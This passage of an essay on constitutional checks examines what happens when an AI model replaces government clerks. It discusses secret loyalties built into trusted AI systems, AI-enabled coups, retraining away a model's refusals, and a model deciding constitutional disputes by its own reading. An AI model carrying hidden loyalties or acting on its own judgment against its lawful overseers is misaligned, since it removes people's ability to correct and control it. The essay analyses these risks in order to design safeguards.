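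In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that statutes and courts do little to restrain a modern American president, especially in a crisis, but that elections and public opinion do a great deal. A president who needs support has to seem trustworthy, and may voluntarily accept limits to do so, for instance by appointing members of the other party. They think Americans worry too much about dictatorship, and call this fear "tyrannophobia", a word Hobbes used for the dread of strong government. The June export order gives some support to their view of the courts, though public opinion does not seem to have compelled Lutnick either.

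Public opinion also depends partly on law. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. The justices had no police force to take the tapes from him. Nixon complied, his support in Congress collapsed when the contents came out, and he resigned sixteen days after the ruling. The ruling was enforced mostly by political pressure, but it gave politicians of both parties a clear way to judge whether the president was obeying the law.

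Posner and Vermeule were also writing about a president whom the whole country watches. A guardian with a small staff does not stand for election, and few voters will know the guardian's name. If a halt harms only the uplands, the guardian may have more to fear from the high court than from the public.

### When a model does the officials' work

All these explanations assume that a ruler needs many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. In the past, people trying to seize power needed soldiers and officials to help them, and many attempts failed because too few did. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but elite troops refused to attack it, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could replace such people with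 AI systems loyal to the leaders alone, that someone could build a secret loyalty into systems a government already trusts, and that a small group could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

A governing model does the work of many of the officials in Dragu and Polborn's theory. It has no career or pension to lose, a later government cannot send it to prison, and it does not have to predict how colleagues will behave. If a minister replaces 400 clerks with a model that twenty technicians maintain, the minister needs the help of twenty people instead of 400 to refuse claims illegally, and can pay those twenty very well or choose them from among friends.

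The forms of override affect this danger differently. A halt makes the minister depend on people again, because clerks have to decide the claims while the model is off, and they can refuse an illegal order. This is a reason to keep some clerks, in addition to clearing the queue. A replacement can have the opposite effect, because a minister who may install any model can choose one that carries out orders the old model would have refused.

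A governing AI would still depend on technicians to keep its data centre working, an electricity company to supply it, and the few firms that can make the most advanced chips. Technicians could stop a model within minutes. An electricity company might need days if the data centre had generators and enough fuel. A chipmaker's refusal to sell would take longest to matter, since a government could keep using its existing chips for years. Even so, a ruler who expects to need new chips has some reason not to alarm the countries that make them.

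These people are a weaker check than the clerks were, because there are fewer of them and they can seldom see what the model is deciding. A technician repairing a cooling pump does not know that the model is rejecting every claim from the uplands, as a clerk ordered to reject them would. Their refusal is also crude, because cutting the power stops lawful decisions along with unlawful ones. They cannot tell whether a model treats claimants fairly, so a public rule would help them most if it referred to something they could observe, such as whether an order to install a new version carries the high court's signature.

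Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, and Anthropic already asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such rules, along with outside checks for hidden loyalties. Copies of a model trained this way would probably all refuse at once, so they would not face the coordination problem that keeps officials obedient.

The drawback is that they would probably also all obey together. Suppose 10,000 clerks each have an independent 10% chance of refusing an illegal order. Almost certainly, between 900 and 1,100 will refuse. If copies of one model do the same work and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none of them will refuse. The training would have to be far more reliable than an ordinary official's conscience to be as good a check, though if it were that reliable, it could be a better one.

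It would also have to specify what makes an order unlawful. If the high court and parliament disagreed about whether the guardian may halt the model, a model that relied on its own reading of the constitution would settle the dispute by obeying one of them, which would put it in the position of Hobbes's judge. Its developers could instead train it to follow the court's signed rulings in such disputes. That would keep the decision with people but make the court's signing key very valuable.

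Anyone with the authority to retrain the model can remove its refusals. A minister who wanted to get rid of 400 stubborn clerks would have to dismiss and replace them, and the newspapers would probably notice, but installing a more obedient model might take a night. A charter could require the consent of the court and the opposition before anyone changed the model's training, and give both the means to test the new version.

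Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to shut down a governing AI, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. If judges could find out whether someone had tampered with the model only by asking the model, they would not meet that standard. They would need their own engineers, and probably AI tools from a different supplier.

A state could also keep some of the older check by leaving part of the work to people. For example, the model might decide the claims, while clerks in each district released the payments and could see how many claimants the model had refused. A minister who replaced the model overnight would still need the clerks to release the payments. The finance ministry would have to pay the clerks every year, including years when nobody gave an unlawful order.
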